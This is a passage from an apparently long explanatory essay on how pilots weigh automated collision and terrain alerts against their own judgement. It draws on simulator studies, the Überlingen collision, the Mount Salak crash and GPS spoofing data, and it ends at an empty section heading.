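The probability rule gave 3 more seconds in the fast blunder, where time was shortest. It also gave fewer false alarms. The fixed-distance rule always triggered when the other aircraft strayed but would have missed by more than 500 feet. The probability rule triggered in about 46% of the slow cases and in nearly all of the fast ones, which barely counted as misses.

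Pritchett and Hansman used three displays: a plain one, one with the fixed-distance boundary drawn on it, and one with the probability boundary. They combined each display with no alert, fixed-distance alerts and probability alerts, and ran four blunders with each of the nine combinations. They used the term "consonance" for cases where the alert and the drawn boundary followed the same rule, and "dissonance" for cases where the rules differed.

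With no alert, people reacted closer to the moment when the rule on their display would have triggered, and this effect was statistically significant for both rules. A line on the screen changed when people thought they were in danger, although the heading and projected path in the previous experiment had made no difference. People seem to find it much easier to compare a symbol with a boundary than to work out a closing speed.

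With alerts, the results are less clear. People reacted soonest after a probability alert when the display showed the probability boundary, and their timing was furthest from the alert when it showed the fixed-distance boundary. Consonance should produce this pattern, but reactions varied so much that the difference could have been due to chance. For fixed-distance alerts, drawing either boundary brought reactions significantly closer to the alert, even though the probability boundary followed a different rule from the alert.

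In an April 1997 symposium paper, Pritchett and Hansman nevertheless concluded that consonance significantly improved people's agreement with alerts. The results support the narrower claim that drawing an alerting boundary changes when people react, but they don't establish that the boundary has to match the alert.

Agreement with an alert is also useful only if the alert is good. In the fast hazardous blunder, people less often reacted too late when they could see the probability boundary. With only 12 runs in each combination, this difference was significant only when the alerts followed the fixed-distance rule and were therefore dissonant with the display. In that case the display showed a better rule than the alert used, and a matching display would have reinforced the worse rule.

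Even with the probability boundary on the screen, participants tended to think probability alerts came too early and to delay their response. When asked how the alerts had affected their decisions, six of the 12 said an alert was an extra consideration in a marginal case, and four said it caught their attention or let them scan the display less often. They were using the alert as evidence, which the instructions allowed.

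Pritchett later ran a larger study with the same combinations of three displays and three alert conditions. In it, 45 people each completed 45 runs, for a total of 2,025, compared with 432 in the earlier experiment. The larger sample would make it much easier to distinguish a real effect of consonance from chance. NASA's abstract describes the design but reports no results.

### Why pilots check, and two remedies

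Pilots may check a command because they fear the system will fail, and Pritchett and Hansman point out that this fear can have opposite effects. If pilots expect the alert to come too late or to command too weak a manoeuvre, they will keep assessing the traffic themselves and may act early or more strongly than commanded. In the first experiment, pilots manoeuvred before any command on 17% of approaches, although they may have learned that every approach included a blunder. If pilots instead expect needless alerts, they will wait for some confirmation before acting. Making the system more sensitive to guard against late alerts will produce more needless ones. Pritchett and Hansman cite a 1994 estimate that TCAS would give false alarms on 10% of normal approaches to runways 1,800 feet apart.

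What a pilot does after checking depends on how his confidence in the system compares with his confidence in his own judgement. He will probably verify the command or ignore it if he has much more confidence in himself, and follow it if he has much more confidence in the system. When the two are about equal, Pritchett and Hansman think the outcome can't be predicted. Pilots complied less when using their favourite displays, perhaps because a clearer picture of the traffic gave them more confidence in their own plans.

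Checking also takes attention away from flying. In the experiment without alerts, people were told that keeping the wings level was their main task. When that task was hard, they largely abandoned it once the other aircraft began to stray.

One remedy is to require pilots to obey the system and to remove any information from the display that might encourage them to do something else. This would address the disagreement directly, but the crew could no longer catch the system's mistakes, which is much of the reason for having pilots make the final decision. Pritchett and Hansman also expect that pilots would react more slowly without warning of what was coming, and might refuse to accept such a system. A designer also couldn't hide everything, because pilots would still have the radio and, in clear weather, the view out the window.

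The other remedy, which they favour, is to show pilots the basis for the alert, including the predicted hazard and the threshold that triggers a command. Pilots could then see quickly why the alert had sounded, and could still overrule it if they had better information. But this gives the crew more to look at, and alerts are partly meant to spare them that work. The probability boundary also changed shape every second, which could be distracting on final approach.

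Some alerting rules may also be too complicated to draw. Pritchett and Hansman accept that this could limit how complex an alerting system should be if pilots are going to judge its commands for themselves. The rules of ACAS X would be hard to draw because its advice comes from a large table of computed penalties rather than a boundary that a designer could draw on a map.

### What a part-task simulator leaves out

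In the two button-pressing experiments, the computer flew every avoidance manoeuvre perfectly. The results show when people decided to act, but not how well a pilot would fly a sudden climb on final approach with flaps and landing gear down. Mistakes also had no consequences. People soon noticed that they could wait without penalty when the other aircraft was going to miss, and often delayed their answer until it had passed.

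The set-up also left out most of the information that competes with an alert in flight. It had no view outside, no high ground and no controller who might contradict the command, as one did at Überlingen in 2002. The airline pilots in the first experiment flew their own manoeuvres, but they too had no view outside and no instructions from a controller.

Hazards were also unrealistically common. In the first experiment, the other aircraft strayed towards the pilot on every approach, while a pilot in service may fly for years without meeting a real blunder. By the odds rule, alerts should have been much more believable in the simulator, yet pilots failed to comply on 40% of approaches. Reasonable doubt about whether a hazard existed is hard to accept as the explanation, unless they brought that doubt from airline flying. It looks more like they disagreed with the escape manoeuvre they were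 told to fly.

For these reasons, the comparisons between displays are more useful than the percentages. Pritchett and Hansman make the same point about their figures for close passes, which they describe as highly dependent on the scenarios.

### Airline crews in a full simulator

An earlier experiment came much closer to airline flying and found far better compliance. In *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989), 16 three-person Boeing 727 crews flew a simulated working day of eight flights in California. The simulator moved and had a view outside, and people playing controllers and other pilots talked to the crews by radio. Four crews had no TCAS, four had TCAS without a traffic display, four had a display that appeared during conflicts, and four had one that was always on.

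On average, pilots began to respond 1.9 seconds after an advisory that required a manoeuvre. The traffic display made no difference to this average. Only one of the 57 responses took longer than 5 seconds, and all 57 were in the commanded direction. Aircraft with transponders came within both 1,000 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically four times on 32 flights without TCAS, but never on 96 flights with it.

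Much of the contrast with the MIT result comes from how the studies defined compliance. Chappell and colleagues reported the direction and speed of the response, while Pritchett and Hansman required the whole vertical path to meet the TCAS standard. The instructions differed too. The 727 crews had spent part of the previous day learning to use TCAS and had passed a quiz on it, while the MIT pilots were told to avoid the traffic by the safest means possible. Most of the 727 encounters also happened away from a parallel runway, so the pilots had no neighbouring approach path to judge the other aircraft against.

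The 727 crews did use their own judgement before TCAS issued a resolution advisory. They had been trained not to manoeuvre on the basis of the traffic display unless they could see the other aircraft. Seven of the eight crews with a display broke this rule, 14 times in all, usually by slowing a descent or levelling off above an aircraft below. Three of the five turns were to avoid aircraft whose transponders didn't report altitude. The crews' comments showed they knew that TCAS can't issue a resolution advisory about such aircraft.

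In other ways the crews trusted the display more than it deserved. Its bearings had a typical error of 2 degrees in one version and 8 degrees in the other, but 11 of the 12 pilots who used each version considered it accurate enough to manoeuvre by. Crews with the permanent display rated TCAS 9.25 out of 10 for helping them spot traffic, compared with 4.3 from crews with no display. Yet every group, including the crews without TCAS, saw about 55% of the aircraft that triggered traffic advisories or would have done so.

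Seeing the other aircraft generally didn't delay crews' response to a command. But crews whose display appeared only during conflicts took 7.3 seconds to reach the commanded vertical speed when they could see the other aircraft, compared with 3.7 seconds when they couldn't. The experiment's rules allowed them to use their own judgement once they had identified the aircraft by eye.

Pilots were also slower to respond when TCAS commanded them to pass through the other aircraft's altitude, averaging 2.9 seconds instead of 1.7. Such a command can look wrong even when it is right. In one encounter, TCAS commanded a climb and the captain told the first officer not to follow it, because he could see the other aircraft above them. He then realised that the other aircraft was descending, which made the climb necessary, so he took the controls and climbed.

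Chappell and colleagues warn that the pilots knew TCAS was under study and received far more alerts than they would in service. They had about one resolution advisory per flight hour, compared with one every 22 hours in an airline trial reported in 1987. A crew that has just handled one advisory is likely to respond faster to the next, so a surprised crew would probably take longer than 1.9 seconds. Recordings of airline flights have since provided direct measurements of compliance.

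More recent simulations have included some of the competing demands that the MIT experiments left out. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, summarised a series of simulations in which airline pilots flew with a full TCAS while an air traffic controller directed them in a busy stream of arrivals into Dallas-Fort Worth. The experimenters urged the pilots to use their best judgement in resolving traffic conflicts. A pilot in that position has to weigh a resolution advisory against the controller's clearance and the other arrivals. This is closer to the choice a crew faces in service than pressing a button with one other aircraft on the screen.

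## The 2002 Überlingen collision and the controller's contrary instruction

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, which had given the crews compatible commands 36 seconds before the collision. The Boeing's crew followed their command, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to do the opposite of theirs.

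### The last minute

The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) draws on the flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Both aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at a right angle, and they were closing at about 710 knots.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
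| 43 | Controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb just as the descent begins | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain starts one |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

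The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display when it was 27 nautical miles away, and had been discussing it for more than a minute before the traffic advisory. They knew it was at their altitude, so when the controller told them to descend because of crossing traffic, his instruction addressed a problem they were already aware of. The instructor in the right-hand seat, who was in command, ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking.

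Then TCAS commanded a climb. The copilot, who was sitting behind the others and had no duties on this flight, pointed this out. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot flying pulled back on the control column for a few seconds. The BFU thinks he did this to slow the descent, not to obey TCAS. The controller's second order ended the discussion. When TCAS commanded a faster climb, only the copilot remarked on it.

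The BFU suggests that the instructor may have had great confidence in controllers, doubted that TCAS could override them, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite command. It could not tell which applied. It assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. If that is right, a radio call that began seven seconds before the TCAS command changed how the crew responded to it. Nobody can test the assumption, but the cockpit recording is consistent with it.

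### What each party could not know

Fifty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's commander said he could see the Boeing. The BFU calculated that the Boeing then looked as large as a 1.5-millimetre dot seen from a metre away, and that with 8 seconds left it still looked only about a centimetre across at that distance. On a moonless night with no ground in view, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or path from its lights until it was too late to avoid it. The Tupolev's crew also had no way of seeing that the Boeing's TCAS had commanded a descent.

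The controller made the crew's search for the other aircraft harder by telling them it was at their 2 o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when it was at 10 o'clock, ahead and to the left. The instructor seems to have searched the wrong part of the sky, and 9 seconds before the collision he was still asking where the other aircraft was.

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers at the Zurich control centre had tolerated for years. He was covering two adjacent workstations and guiding a late Airbus to another airport while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. He ordered the descent at least a minute too late to keep the required separation. He did not know about either TCAS command. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds and first showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision. By then he had seen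 the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to the Airbus. A call from the Airbus overlapped with the Boeing's report of its TCAS descent, and he didn't hear the report. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, later accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

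The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the descent command came, because his copilot had just left for the lavatory. The captain began descending within about two seconds but couldn't report it at once, partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

The BFU found that the Boeing's crew had responded correctly. Russia argued that they could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could hear the controller telling it to descend. To do so, they would have had to work out that the call concerned the aircraft on their display, then disobey TCAS based on that inference. Russia's statement is in the appendices to the German report, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

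Russia also argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have climbed, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them the traffic was above them. That helps explain why they kept descending, but not why they didn't climb when TCAS first commanded it. They had barely left 36,000 feet at that point, and the controller didn't mention the traffic's level until about 16 seconds later.

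### Two good solutions that cancelled out

According to the BFU, the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. The TCAS commands would also have produced a safe vertical gap if both crews had followed them accurately, according to simulations cited in Switzerland's statement.

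The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed their automated alert to descend while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, which removed the separation the Boeing was creating. The Tupolev would have been safer ignoring both the controller and its own alert to climb. If it had stayed level, the Boeing's descent alone would have opened a gap of several hundred feet.

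The odds rule for combining evidence would not have helped the Tupolev's crew much, because the controller and TCAS had both identified a hazard. Their instructions for avoiding it conflicted, and the right one depended on what the Boeing was about to do. The two aircraft's TCAS units had already coordinated their commands, so "climb" also implied that the Boeing was being told to descend. The controller didn't know the Boeing would move, so his order didn't account for it. An instructor who thought of TCAS as a second, less authoritative opinion about the traffic would have missed that difference.

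Switzerland wanted the investigators to list the Tupolev's failure to stop at 35,000 feet, as it was supposed to, as a further cause. The aircraft passed through that altitude at about 1,900 feet per minute. If it had levelled off exactly there and nothing else had changed, it would have crossed about 110 feet above the Boeing's altitude at impact. That might have prevented the collision, but by a very small margin.

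### The Japan Airlines near-collision of January 2001

Almost the same conflict had arisen 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo was approaching a DC-10 of the same airline in level flight. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the flight numbers and gave the instruction to the 747. TCAS then commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain had already begun to descend and continued, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

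This time it was daylight and the pilots could see each other. The 747's captain pushed the nose down sharply at the last moment and passed beneath the DC-10, missing it by about 135 metres. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people on the 747, but everyone on both aircraft survived.

The captain used the view outside to avoid a collision with a last-second dive, but this is poor evidence that pilots can rely on that view, because following TCAS would probably have resolved the conflict much earlier and more gently. In a report published in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision, the Japanese investigators asked ICAO to make clear that pilots should follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

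### What the rules said, and how they changed

In its operating procedures before the accident, ICAO described TCAS as an aid to pilots and stated that nothing in the procedures should stop captains "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The procedures did not cover the case in which a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions. ICAO did warn that pilots must avoid manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it put the warning in an attachment to a volume of mainly technical specifications, which the BFU thought was the wrong place for it.

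The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority, but it also told pilots to follow an advisory without delay when it conflicted with their clearance. The Tupolev's flight manual was even less consistent. It described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and listed the response to "Climb, climb" as a recommendation, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command. The manual could therefore have supported both the instructor's decision to follow the controller and the copilot's objection.

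In 1998, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities issued guidance telling pilots to follow the resolution advisory if they received conflicting instructions. But the guidance had no legal force for either operator, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, was a member.

The crews' training differed too. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS responses in a simulator, but not with a contradictory order from a controller. The Tupolev's pilots had studied the system and passed a test but had no simulator practice, and their airline said they had never experienced a TCAS event in flight. The BFU concluded that the regulations as a whole were incomplete and partly contradictory, and it listed this among the causes. In its view, the only procedure compatible with the design of TCAS was to comply at once and then tell the controller.

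ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003 and now instructs pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Pilots may still decline a manoeuvre that would endanger the aircraft, and ICAO kept the general sentence about best judgement.

The new rule removed the ambiguity, but some crews still follow the controller. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes seven events, and in three of them the crew followed the controller's solution instead of TCAS's. The events were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common this is.

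### Reversing a command

A change to the TCAS software also addressed this problem, by protecting a crew that complies when the other crew doesn't. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried at Überlingen, could already reverse a command during an encounter, but only if the aircraft had swapped vertical positions and were then more than 100 feet apart in height. This condition prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended at similar rates and stayed too close in height to meet the condition. Because the conflict continued, the Boeing's TCAS commanded a faster descent, towards the altitude where the aircraft collided.

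Version 7.1 checks whether an aircraft is responding correctly to its command. If it isn't, TCAS can reverse the command to the crew that is complying, for example from "Descend" to "Climb, climb now". It also changes the other crew's command to match what they are already doing. According to EUROCONTROL, a reversal requires that at least 10 seconds have passed since the first command, so that the crew has had a chance to respond, and that at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach.

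At Überlingen, those limits would have allowed a reversal between 26 and 4 seconds before the collision. If it had come with 10 seconds left, when the Boeing was descending at about 2,700 feet per minute, and the captain had responded as quickly and firmly as the FAA expects for such commands, the Boeing would have ended up roughly 300 feet higher than if it had kept descending. With 4 seconds left, the gain would have been about 13 feet. A reversal would also have stopped the Tupolev crew's TCAS command from contradicting the controller's instruction to descend.

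A reversal depends on the non-complying crew continuing as before. If they change their minds just as the commands reverse, both aircraft may again move the same way. The Tupolev's pilot began to pull back on the column 5 seconds before the collision. Version 7.1 makes it less dangerous for a crew to disobey a command, but a late reversal still leaves both crews very little time. From December 2015, European rules required version 7.1 on all aircraft that must carry TCAS.

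### Conflict alerts on the ground

Controllers have their own automated warning, the short-term conflict alert, which uses radar tracks to predict when two aircraft will come too close. At Zurich, the visual alert was unavailable because technicians had put the radar system into a fallback mode. It would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, well before TCAS alerted either crew. An audible alert did sound, but nobody in the control room noticed it, and by then the controller had already seen the conflict.

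An earlier warning to the controller makes his instruction less likely to coincide with a TCAS command. To see how much earlier warnings could help, Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, examined incidents from several European countries. They then simulated encounters with the features of conflicts in European radar recordings, using models of how controllers and pilots respond.

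The designers of a ground alert have to choose how serious a predicted conflict must be to trigger it. An alert that warns of any loss of separation helps controllers keep aircraft apart, but some of its warnings are unnecessary. Limiting it to major losses reduces the number of warnings but makes it less useful for keeping aircraft apart. Aveneau and colleagues found some interaction with TCAS in every configuration they investigated, so adjusting the settings can't eliminate it. Controllers can limit the interaction by using procedures suited to how their alert is set up.

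### Should controllers see TCAS commands?

At Überlingen, the controller repeated his order to descend 7 seconds after the Tupolev's TCAS had commanded a climb. TCAS could send its commands to the ground automatically, but nobody had yet activated that function. An ICAO rule already barred controllers from contradicting an advisory that a pilot had reported, but it applies only after the pilot reports, and a crew that has decided to follow the controller may never do so.

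EUROCONTROL's *Report on RA Downlink Contingency Tree Study* (2007) sets out the case for displaying TCAS advisories on the controller's screen. At the time, a controller could learn of an advisory only from the pilot or from an unexpected change in altitude, often many seconds late. The report calls controllers' instructions contrary to TCAS "commonplace". Displaying the advisory could stop a controller from giving such an instruction or prompt him to withdraw one he had already given.

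The display could also encourage a controller to intervene when it would be better to say nothing. The study therefore considered that a controller might respond to a displayed command by giving a new instruction, good or bad. Delay is another problem, because if the command appeared only when the radar updated, every 12 seconds, up to a third of the 36 seconds available at Überlingen could have passed before the controller saw it.

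To weigh these effects, the study used a contingency tree, which maps the events that could lead to a collision and combines their probabilities. The tree covered whether the command reached the controller, whether he then spoke to the pilot, how the pilot reacted and how that changed the risk. Many of the probabilities were still best guesses. The preliminary result was at most a marginal safety benefit, which could also depend on the technology and the airspace. EUROCONTROL warned that the benefit could easily disappear once better figures were available. The argument for the display is strongest where it keeps a controller from speaking, and the calculation was uncertain largely because nobody had measured how often that would happen.

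## The 2012 Mount Salak crash and terrain warnings that crews disbelieve

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a sales demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into a ridge of Mount Salak in West Java, killing all 45 people on board. Its terrain warning system first sounded 38 seconds before impact, but the captain switched off the alert because he thought the stored map might be wrong. Nobody had contradicted the alert, whereas the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had received a conflicting order from a controller.

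### The last three minutes

The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (NTSC) reconstructs the flight from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. The crew flew south-south-west at 10,000 feet, then asked to descend to 6,000 feet and fly a right-hand circle. The captain explained that they would otherwise be too high for the landing. He steered the circle by setting a series of headings on the autopilot, ending with 174 degrees, almost due south.

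He then talked about the terrain display and fuel consumption with a guest in the cockpit who represented a possible buyer. Shortly afterwards, the aircraft reached 174 degrees, stopped turning and left the circle. Five seconds later, the copilot spoke of waiting until the turn was complete, so he seems not to have noticed that it had ended.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 162 | Captain shows the guest the terrain display while heading north-east, and the guest remarks that it is flat |
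| 93 | Aircraft stops turning and flies south |
| 57 | Captain tells the copilot to request a descent to 1,600 feet |
| 42 | Aircraft begins a right turn |
| 38 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 36 to 30 | "Avoid terrain", six times |
| 28 | Captain switches off the terrain warnings |
| 14 | Last moment for a successful escape, according to simulator tests |
| 7 | "Gear not down" |
| 0 | Impact at about 6,000 feet |

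During the warnings, the copilot asked, "What is that?" The captain switched the system off and said, "may be ... data base". Neither pilot spoke for the next 20 seconds.

Test pilots from Sukhoi and a Russian research institute later flew the final segment in a simulator loaded with the same terrain data. The warning system worked properly, and the pilots could avoid the ridge if they acted within 24 seconds of the first warning. By that measure, the captain still had 14 seconds when he switched the system off. The test pilots knew what was coming, so a surprised crew might have had a little less time.

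The "Gear not down" warning came from a separate system, which sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. That system uses the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, so a fault in the stored map could not have caused the warning. It was good independent evidence that the ground was close, but it came seven seconds after the last chance to escape.

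### What the crew knew about the mountains

The NTSC concluded that the crew didn't know they were near mountains. Their chart gave the mountain's height but had no contours, and it didn't show the training area they were circling. Another instrument chart showed both, but it wasn't on the aircraft.

Published minimum altitudes could have made up for the missing contours. South of the airport, the minimum was 6,900 feet out to 25 nautical miles and 13,200 feet beyond that. The crew had asked for 6,000 feet, and they crashed 28 miles out. A pilot with those minimums in mind would have had reason to believe a terrain warning.

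Cloud probably hid the mountain. The copilot mentioned dark cloud ahead while the aircraft was pointing towards the mountain, and later said the ground was sometimes visible through gaps. The crew could have seen flat ground through a gap below them without learning that there was a ridge several miles away.

The terrain display had the same limitation when the captain demonstrated it. The aircraft was then heading north-east, towards lowland and the Java Sea. "No problem with terrain, at this moment," the captain said, and the guest agreed. The NTSC thinks this exchange may have convinced the captain that the whole area was flat. But the guest may have been describing the same stretch of lowland that the display covered, in which case his remark added little to what the display already showed.

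When the warning sounded, both navigation displays would have switched to terrain automatically. In the simulator, they showed a solid red area one to three miles away, to the right of the aircraft's original path. Switching off the warnings also removed this picture. The terrain picture and the spoken warning both depended on the stored map, so a captain who distrusted the map had a reason to distrust both. He needed another source, such as the radio altimeter or the minimum altitudes, to check his theory, and checking would have taken time he needed for the climb.

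As lead test pilot, he had supervised the equipment's certification tests and taken part in nine of the flights. That experience may have made a data fault come to mind more easily, although this is conjecture. The system's manual also partly supported him. It required immediate action on a red warning, but it allowed pilots who doubted an alert's reliability to switch off the look-ahead function and contact customer support. Switching it off makes sense for a recurring fault at a familiar airport but is dangerous in cloud at an unfamiliar one.

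### What the radar service did not provide

A controller's warning, based on a separate map, could have given the crew an independent check on their own terrain warnings. Jakarta's radar system could alert controllers to aircraft near or below the minimum safe altitude, but nobody had entered the terrain around Mount Salak. The radar service had also set no minimum altitudes for guiding aircraft, and the system's audible alarm was off.

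The controller was handling 14 aircraft without an assistant or a supervisor. His flight data listed the Superjet as a Su-30 fighter, because a colleague had found no entry for the airliner and chosen another Sukhoi. The controller assumed a military aircraft could use the training area, which extends from the ground to 6,000 feet, and approved the descent.

Indonesian rules made controllers responsible for keeping an instrument flight clear of terrain only when they were steering it by radar. The controller's approval of 6,000 feet therefore did not mean that the altitude was safe. The crew may have thought it did, although nothing they said on the recording settles this. The controller did not notice that the aircraft had disappeared from his screen until more than 15 minutes after the crash.

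### How a terrain warning is computed

The Superjet's terrain warning system projected the aircraft's path up to two minutes ahead and compared it with a stored table of ground elevations. For straight flight, it searched a narrow strip whose starting width allowed for position error. The strip widened by 1.5 degrees on each side, which adds only about 800 feet per side at five nautical miles. Keeping the strip narrow prevents needless alerts about hills that the aircraft will fly past.

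The terrain warning system searches two minutes ahead, and in a turn its search area follows the curve for up to 90 degrees. At Mount Salak, the first warning came four seconds after the aircraft began turning right, towards the high ground. This helps explain why the system gave only 38 seconds of warning.

The software also uses the aircraft's weight, engine condition and other data to estimate how steeply it can climb. If a climb would clear the ground, the software commands "Pull up". If a climb might not be enough, it announces "Avoid terrain", meaning that the crew may also need to turn. The change of wording at Mount Salak therefore indicated a worse situation, which a crew would have missed if they took the new warning for a repeat of the old one.

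The calculation depends on position, altitude and the stored map, and an error in any of them can produce a false warning:

- If the computed position is wrong by a few miles, the software may compare the aircraft's height with a ridge that is nowhere near its path.
- Some operators set their altimeters to read zero on the runway instead of at sea level. At an airfield 2,000 feet above sea level, an aircraft 1,500 feet above the runway would then have a reading of 1,500 feet. Software that took this as height above sea level would place the aircraft 500 feet underground.
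- The map may contain a wrong elevation or lack a runway. Near a known runway, the software permits an aircraft to get low. Without one, it treats a normal landing as a descent into the ground.

These false warnings are believable because the software calculates correctly from a wrong input. The crew hears the usual voice and sees a matching red area on the display.

### The missing airfield at Smolensk

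On 10 April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tupolev 154 crashed in fog while approaching Smolensk North airfield in Russia. All 96 people on board died, including President Lech Kaczyński. The airfield was not in the terrain warning system's database. The system issued "Terrain ahead" and "Pull up" warnings, and the crew continued below the minimum height for the approach without the runway in sight.

At an airfield missing from the database, the look-ahead function can be expected to warn on safe approaches as well as dangerous ones. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a warning there is weak evidence that an approach is too low. The crew had better evidence in the minimum height and the absence of a visible runway, which were both reasons to climb. They were also reading their height from the radio altimeter while crossing a dip in the ground before the runway, which made them seem higher above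 the airfield than they were.

Unlike the Polish crew, the Superjet's crew at Mount Salak had almost no reason to discount the look-ahead warning. They were far from any runway and their terrain database was correct, so nothing about the place made a warning routine. The two crews heard nearly the same words, and a crew can tell these situations apart only by knowing what the database contains, which is much easier to find out before the flight than during a warning.

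### Causes and response times in airline data

Honeywell, which makes the widely used EGPWS terrain warning system, analysed recordings from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012. IATA, the airlines' trade association, published the results in *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019). IATA had not verified them independently and offered no newer measurements, but believed they were still valid.

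Most alerts from the look-ahead and runway-based functions came from faulty inputs or databases. In 44% of cases the destination runway was missing from the database, often because the airline hadn't installed the latest version, which Honeywell updates every 56 days. Only about 2% of alerts came from a premature descent or from flying towards terrain or an obstacle, if the labels on the study's chart follow the order of its slices.

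The Superjet captain's guess that the database was at fault was therefore not absurd for terrain alerts in general, although his aircraft had another manufacturer's system. He wasn't about to land, so alerts caused by runways missing from the database can be excluded, which raises the share of genuine threats from 2% to nearly 4%. In the earlier worked example, acting was justified if the chance of a genuine threat was above about 0.1%. By that standard, climbing would have been the right decision by a wide margin even if a database fault was the most likely explanation.

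IATA's advice fits this calculation. At night or in cloud, crews should respond to cautions and warnings at once, without stopping to diagnose them. In daylight with good visibility, they should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe.

The study timed pilots from the alert until the aircraft's nose had risen by more than 1.4 degrees. Response times were similar for cautions and warnings, and across alert types. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reported on the same research for the Flight Safety Foundation and gave two seconds as the most common response time.

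But Honeywell timed only the alerts that pilots responded to. A crew that switched off the warning, as the Superjet's did, would not appear in the figures. The study therefore gives no compliance rate, and its response times can't show how often pilots disbelieve a terrain warning. A pilot who raised the nose may also not have climbed hard enough, or may have raised it for some other reason.

The recordings show that in 65% of cases, neither pilot had selected the terrain display before the alert. Without it, a pilot has less information to compare with a warning and may find the warning more surprising.

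### False warnings from satellite interference

Older terrain warning systems without satellite positioning gave many more unwanted alerts of some kinds, so IATA recommended feeding satellite positions directly to the equipment. IATA still recommended satellite positioning in 2025, although interference had by then made the satellite position a common source of error.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, and crews usually notice the lost position quickly. Spoofing, which can be much harder to spot, broadcasts false signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position, time or altitude. Militaries use both against drones and missiles, and airliners fly through the affected areas. El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), a reprint of BBC reporting, describes a Royal Air Force aircraft over Estonia whose transponder suddenly placed it 300 kilometres away,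 moving at 11 kilometres per hour over a lake in Russia.

If the terrain warning system (EGPWS) receives a false position, it looks up terrain data for the wrong place. It also combines satellite altitude with other height measurements, so a false altitude may make it calculate a flight path that meets the terrain. Either error can trigger a "Pull up" command when the aircraft is thousands of feet above anything it could hit.

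The cause, spoofing, has become widespread. According to The Wall Street Journal (2024), the number of flights spoofed each day rose from a few dozen in February 2024 to more than 1,100 in August. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, a Ukrainian summary of an article in The Telegraph, reports 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. The places affected change with the conflicts. El Mostrador reports that cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025, and that the number of flights affected in the Gulf rose from 99 in February 2026 to 5,381 in March.

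These figures count false positions, not false terrain warnings, which also depend on the equipment, the false location and the aircraft's height. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight operations staff, called the number of false alerts "astounding" in its 2024 report, as quoted in AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), but that judgement doesn't show how often they occur.

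The evidence that some crews obey the false warnings is firmer. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, described false "Pull up" alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led to steep climbs that the crews had not coordinated with air traffic control. Cruising airliners are often only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute covers that distance in 20 seconds. A terrain warning also silences TCAS resolution advisories, so a false alert that prompts a climb raises the risk of a midair collision while removing one protection against it.

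### What crews are told to do

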